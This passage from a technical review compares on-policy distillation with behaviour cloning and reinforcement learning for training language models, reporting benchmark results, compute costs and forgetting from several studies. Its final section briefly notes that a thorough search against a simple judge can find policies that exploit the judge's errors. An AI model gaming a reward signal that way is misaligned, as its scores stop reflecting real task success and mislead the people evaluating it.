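| After 70% documents, 30% chat | 36 | 79 |
| The same, then on-policy distillation | 41 | 83 |

The original model also generated the chat answers in the mixture, so cloning its answers preserved less than distilling from it afterwards. No proportion of chat data kept the score at 85%.

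Thinking Machines also fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on answers the model itself had written, which made it worse at following instructions at every practical learning rate. The company's explanation is that each batch differs slightly from the model's average behaviour, so the first updates change the model and the stored answers no longer come from the current policy.

This test is better evidence about labels than about states. Suppose the model gives each of two tokens a probability of 0.5. A stored answer contains one of them, and the log loss pushes that token's score up and the other's down. These pushes cancel on average but not within a batch. In on-policy distillation with a teacher identical to the student, the log ratio is zero for every token, so the gradient is zero. But the gradient would also be zero if the student learned from the same stored answers with the teacher's full probabilities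 as labels.

### Savings reported for on-policy distillation

Thinking Machines also measured how much computation on-policy distillation saves. Its student, Qwen3-8B-Base, had already learned from recorded answers to 400,000 prompts and scored 60% on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition. About 150 steps of on-policy distillation, using about 77,000 prompts, raised its score to 70%. Extrapolating from its cloning runs, the company estimated that cloning would need about 2 million prompts to reach 70%.

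On that estimate, on-policy distillation needs a ninth of the computation if the recordings already exist, and about a thirtieth if a large teacher model still has to generate them. The two methods differ in their teacher as well as in the states they train on. QwQ-32B generated the recordings, while Qwen3-8B scored the student's own answers because it worked slightly better than the larger Qwen3-32B.

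The report also quotes results from the developers of Qwen3. Starting from a clone that scored 55.0%, reinforcement learning reached 67.6% after 17,920 GPU-hours, while on-policy distillation reached 74.4% after 1,800. In Thinking Machines' own test, distilling a model trained by reinforcement learning back into its starting point took 50 to 100 times less computation than the original training. Both methods train on the learner's own states, so the savings come from scoring each token rather than each whole answer. Distillation also requires a teacher that has already been trained.

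### Changing only whose text the student continues

Distillation allows a cleaner test because a teacher can give next-token probabilities after any text. Researchers can therefore take the text from either the teacher or the student and keep the rest of the training the same. Zhao and colleagues tested all four combinations in their two-by-two table of states and KL directions. The student was Qwen3-0.6B-Base, and the teachers were 4- and 8-billion-parameter models from the same family.

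Every run used the same mathematics problems and learning rate, and lasted 1,000 steps. Short training capped answers at 128 tokens and long training at 4,096. The table averages the runs' published accuracies, in per cent, over both teachers and four mathematics benchmarks.

| Training length | KL direction | Teacher's text | Student's text | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 tokens | Forward | 30.7 | 29.2 | −1.6 |
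| 128 tokens | Reverse | 32.8 | 34.5 | +1.7 |
| 4,096 tokens | Forward | 31.7 | 35.8 | +4.0 |
| 4,096 tokens | Reverse | 33.4 | 36.5 | +3.1 |

Overall, the student's own text added 1.80 percentage points. The gain was 3.55 points after long training and almost nothing after short training, where a loss with forward KL cancelled a gain with reverse KL. After long training, the gain was largest on two of the easier benchmarks and on a small set of competition problems. On the 2024 AIME, where hardly any student solved anything, it was zero. (With reverse KL, long training on the student's own text also produced the length failure described earlier, with answers that nearly always ran to the limit.)

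Each step on the student's text costs more. For 128-token answers and the smaller teacher, Zhao and colleagues count the operations per step, in units of a trillion:

| | Teacher's text, probabilities stored | Student's text |
|---|---|---|
| Student writes the answers | 0 | 7.7 |
| Teacher scores them | 0 | 53.1 |
| Student learns from them | 23.2 | 23.2 |
| Total | 23.2 | 84.0 |

One training step on the student's own text therefore takes as much computation as 3.6 steps on stored text. With reverse KL, students that learned from stored text reached 38% to 40% on the MATH500 benchmark with far less computation than students that learned from their own text. This comparison leaves out the computation needed to produce the stored text. It also covers only short training runs, in which using the student's own text brought little or no benefit to offset the extra computation.

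### The same test with more than one learning rate

Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar ran a similar experiment in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* but also varied the learning rate. Their main student was a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, and their main teachers had 8 billion. They first trained a separate teacher for each of three tasks: medical questions, science questions and Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle. They did three training runs of 150 steps in each setting.

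The best average accuracy was 72% when training on text from the student and 73% when training on text from the teacher. The KL direction mattered more. Forward KL gave between 71% and 73% with either source of text and either learning rate, while reverse KL gave between 35% and 72%.

To test how the source of the text affects training, Piskorz and colleagues wrote training answers with a blend of the teacher and student models. They varied the blend gradually, from text likely only under the teacher to text likely only under the student. With forward KL and the lower learning rate, accuracy on Countdown stayed above 80% and varied by only 5.2 percentage points over the whole range. Reverse KL did much better when the text was close to the student's own.

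Forgetting increased with the learning rate. At the lower rate, the average score on seven unrelated benchmarks changed by at most 1.3 percentage points. At a rate five times higher, it fell by 11.2 to 14.0 points, regardless of the source of the training text. When Piskorz and colleagues tried a range of rates on Countdown, the teacher's text caused slightly less forgetting than the student's in nearly every comparison. The lower rate also left 85% to 90% of the network's weights practically unchanged, compared with 52% to 60% at the higher rate. With forward KL, accuracy on the new tasks was almost as high at the lower rate, so most of the forgetting was avoidable.

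Zhao and colleagues used an even lower learning rate and found no meaningful forgetting. After short training with the 4-billion-parameter teacher, their students averaged between 55.25% and 55.46% on four general benchmarks, compared with 55.24% before training. For a given KL direction, the source of the text changed this average by less than 0.1 percentage points. These results are evidence against the claim that training on the learner's own states protects older abilities, at least in distillation. Studies that compared fine-tuning with reinforcement learning at different learning rates may have measured the effect of the rate rather than the method.

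Training on the student's own text did help on harder problems. Piskorz and colleagues tested students trained on the ordinary Countdown puzzle on a version with four numbers, without further training. Students trained on text close to their own had accuracies 10% to 15% higher than those trained on text close to the teacher's, with both KL directions.

It also affected what else the student learned from its teacher. In one test, Piskorz and colleagues told the teacher to reason in Spanish. Three of the four combinations produced students that nearly always answered in Spanish, but the student trained on its own text with reverse KL mostly kept to English. They suggest that when the teacher reads a half-finished English answer, it still gives a good deal of probability to continuing in English. Reverse KL lets the student keep answering in English.

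### Why the two studies disagree

Answer length is the simplest explanation. In the three main tasks of Piskorz and colleagues, the teachers' answers averaged between 94 and 135 tokens, about the length at which Zhao and colleagues also found a tie. If a student makes a serious slip once in 1,000 tokens, 11% of its 120-token answers contain a slip, but 98% of its 4,096-token answers do. A student trained only on the teacher's text has little practice in continuing after one.

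Piskorz and colleagues also tested Qwen models on mathematics problems with longer answers, averaging 622 tokens. Training on the student's own text with reverse KL and the lower learning rate gave the best result. This is weak support, because all the scores lay between 53.3% and 59.0% and each setting had only one run.

The learning rate is another possible explanation. Zhao and colleagues used one rate throughout, and it may have suited the student's text better than the teacher's. Later experiments by a group at Apple and Duke University found that cloning often needs a higher rate than on-policy distillation. The tie after short training suggests that the shared rate didn't severely handicap training on the teacher's text, but the best rate could change with the length of the answers. An experiment with long answers and a separately tuned rate for each source would settle this.

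In both studies, the lead that some students held after distillation disappeared with reinforcement learning. When Piskorz and colleagues continued training on a harder Countdown puzzle, the strongest final models came from students that had learned from the teacher's text, although these had started near 0%. In Zhao and colleagues' study, long training on the student's own text led by 36.1% to 32.6%, but both groups averaged about 32% after 1,000 further steps of reinforcement learning. A lead after distillation may therefore matter little to a developer who plans to train further.

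### Several teachers and a well-tuned clone

Some developers train a separate expert for each skill and then combine them in one model. In the Apple and Duke study, *Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging*, Xie, Friedman and colleagues (2026) tested whether this requires on-policy distillation. They used reinforcement learning to train experts from each of four base models, which had 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, and then taught each base model to imitate all of its experts. One set of experts covered mathematics, instruction following and database queries. The other covered three multi-step tasks, in which the model acts, sees the result and acts again.

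The researchers tuned each method's learning rate separately and kept only the experts' successful runs. Accuracy is the share of the experts' improvement that the student recovered. With the 8-billion-parameter model, cloning scored 98.2% on the first set of tasks and 99.0% on the second, while on-policy distillation scored 97.9% and 99.3%. Two intermediate methods did about as well. No method was consistently best across the four models.

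One would expect this from the theorem of Foster and colleagues. Each expert started from the same network as the student, so the student could probably represent it. Keeping only successful runs also removes many of the mistakes that make a noisy expert's recordings hard to use. Without this filter, cloning's recovery fell by 6.5 to 7.0 percentage points, and on-policy distillation's fell by less than 2.

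Xie and colleagues then repeated four published comparisons in which on-policy distillation had outperformed behaviour cloning. They tuned the learning rates of both methods and trained the clone on filtered recordings.

| Original study | Published: cloning | Published: on-policy | Repeated: cloning | Repeated: on-policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-MOPD | 25.7 | 31.2 | 32.1 | 32.6 |
| SKD | 18.7 | 25.3 | 22.3 | 25.1 |
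| TCOD | 28.8 | 63.1 | 75.2 | 78.0 |
| ReOPD | 45.0 | 51.0 | 54.6 | 54.7 |

On-policy distillation was still ahead each time, but by at most 2.8 points. Much of the large gap in the TCOD study came from the clone's setup, because the training software by default trained it on only the last message of each run. Once the clone learned from every action, it reached 65.7% even before tuning. In three of the four cases, Xie and colleagues chose their settings on the same benchmarks they report, which probably inflates the results of both methods.

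The results were more mixed with larger teachers. When 8-billion-parameter experts taught a 1.7-billion-parameter student, cloning taught the target tasks better but caused a larger loss of performance on other tasks. The last column gives the average change on benchmarks outside the experts' training.

| Tasks | Method | Improvement recovered | Change elsewhere, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed skills | Cloning | 92.5% | −9.2 |
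| Mixed skills | On-policy distillation | 77.4% | −2.3 |
| Many-step tasks | Cloning | 99.3% | −14.8 |
| Many-step tasks | On-policy distillation | 73.3% | −3.3 |

Research on learners too small to copy their expert would suggest the opposite result on the target tasks. One possible reason for the difference is that the larger teachers gave a poor training signal on the small student's half-finished answers, a weakness that earlier experiments found in other models. The learning rate may account for some of the forgetting, which would make the forgetting weaker evidence for on-policy training. The rates that worked best for cloning were about five times those for on-policy distillation, the same ratio that separated mild from severe forgetting in the experiments of Piskorz and colleagues. Xie and colleagues chose each rate for its accuracy on the target tasks, so a lower rate might have preserved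 much more performance on other tasks with only a small loss of accuracy on the target ones.

### Is it cheaper or more expensive?

With the 8-billion-parameter model, on-policy distillation took 383 GPU-hours on the mixed skills, and cloning took 26. On the many-step tasks the figures were 416 and 18. On-policy distillation was therefore 15 to 23 times as expensive, while Thinking Machines found it 9 to 30 times cheaper. The two estimates measure different things:

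| Source | On-policy distillation compared with cloning | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines | 9 to 30 times cheaper | Operations needed to raise one score from 60% to 70%, with the cost of cloning extrapolated |
| Zhao and colleagues | 3.6 times more expensive | Operations per step, short answers |
| Xie and colleagues | 15 to 23 times more expensive | GPU-hours for complete runs that ended at similar accuracy |

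In the Thinking Machines experiment, the clone had already made its easy gains. Going from 60% to 70% would have taken five times as much data, so even a resource-intensive step was worthwhile if it helped the clone learn something it learned slowly from recordings. In the Apple and Duke experiment, the clone could learn nearly everything from a modest set of recordings, so using extra resources brought no benefit.

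Operation counts also understate how long on-policy training takes. A model generates its answer one token at a time, which leaves much of the hardware idle. Zhao and colleagues estimate that generating answers accounts for only 9% of the operations, but Xie and colleagues found that it took 86% to 96% of the time of each on-policy step. On the many-step tasks, the student also needs a live environment to act in.

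Recordings, by contrast, need to be made only once, and developers can reuse them every time they try another learning rate. Xie and colleagues leave the resources needed to make them out of their figures. They also tried averaging the experts' weights, which requires no training. This recovered 99.0% of the improvement with the 8-billion-parameter model but only 87.3% with the smallest.

### Navigation and household tasks

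Most of the experiments so far involve written answers, where a mistake has no consequences for the learner. Two of the tasks are closer to robotics and driving because each action changes what the learner sees next.

In Chu and colleagues' street navigation test, which used real street images, a model trained on routes in New York completed 77.8% of routes in other cities after reinforcement learning, and 11.1% after more fine-tuning instead. The previous best result on that benchmark was 44.0%. The difference between the two methods is large, but they also used different scores and feedback.

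The second is ALFWorld, a simulation in which a model does household tasks by typing commands. The repeated TCOD comparison used it with a 3-billion-parameter student and a 7-billion-parameter teacher, and tested both in familiar and unfamiliar surroundings. The table shows success rates in per cent.

| | Familiar (140 tasks) | Unfamiliar (134 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 84.2 | 84.3 |
| Tuned cloning | 77.4 | 73.0 |
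| On-policy distillation | 81.4 | 74.6 |

Both students did worse in unfamiliar surroundings, and the advantage of on-policy distillation shrank from 4.0 points to 1.6. Results varied between runs by about as much as these advantages, so they don't establish a difference between the students in either familiar or unfamiliar surroundings. They also don't suggest that learning from its own states prepared the student better for new surroundings.

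Such tasks don't show that a robot can do without practice in its own states. A model that chooses among a few commands can match the expert exactly, and a language-model teacher that samples its answers at random shows the student many different situations. In the lane example, by contrast, the steering is continuous and the recording contains a single state, so the clone could not learn how to steer back to the centre at any learning rate. In the simulated robot tasks of Song and colleagues, where the clone saw less than its expert, long runs hurt cloning more than they hurt DAgger.

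### When judging is easier than producing

There is also a theoretical reason to doubt that on-policy training should help. Developers often train a *reward model* to predict which of two answers people prefer, then use it to score a language model's own answers. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) point out in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* that this two-step method can only lose information, because the reward model is trained only on the recorded preferences and the text the language model generates adds no new information about people. Fitting the language model directly to the same data should work at least as well, yet the two-step method gives the best results.

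Of the explanations they examined, the best supported is a *generation-verification gap*, meaning that it is easier to judge an answer than to produce one. In the card game, for example, checking that the cards 4, 7, 8 and 8 can make 24 as (7 − 8/8) × 4 takes three steps. Finding that expression may mean searching through thousands of ways to order the cards, choose the operations and place the brackets.

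Learning a simple judge takes less data than learning a complicated policy. Suppose there are about a million candidate policies but only 16 candidate judges, and each judge scores one policy highest. Singling out a policy directly takes about 20 bits of information from the data, but singling out a judge takes only 4. Reinforcement learning then searches for the policy that the chosen judge scores highest. The search takes computation but no further data, because it can only end at one of 16 policies. Learning a judge first creates no information, since direct fitting would also need only 4 bits if it were restricted to those 16 policies.

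The argument fits the card game well, where the checker is a short program that needs only a small edit when a rule changes. It implies little benefit where judging is as hard as producing. Street navigation may be such a case, since telling whether a turn was right takes some knowledge of the route, but reinforcement learning helped there too. On-policy distillation doesn't fit the argument easily either, because its judge is a complete language model. A simple judge can also be wrong, and a thorough search will then find policies that exploit its errors.

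Even where the argument holds, it explains the value of a judge more than that of the learner's own states. Xie and colleagues used judges to discard the experts' failed runs. Clones trained on the remaining runs, with separately tuned learning rates, performed as well as on-policy distillation. Such filtering works only if the expert sometimes succeeds and the student can copy its successes. Otherwise the student has to produce successful answers itself before the judge can score them.
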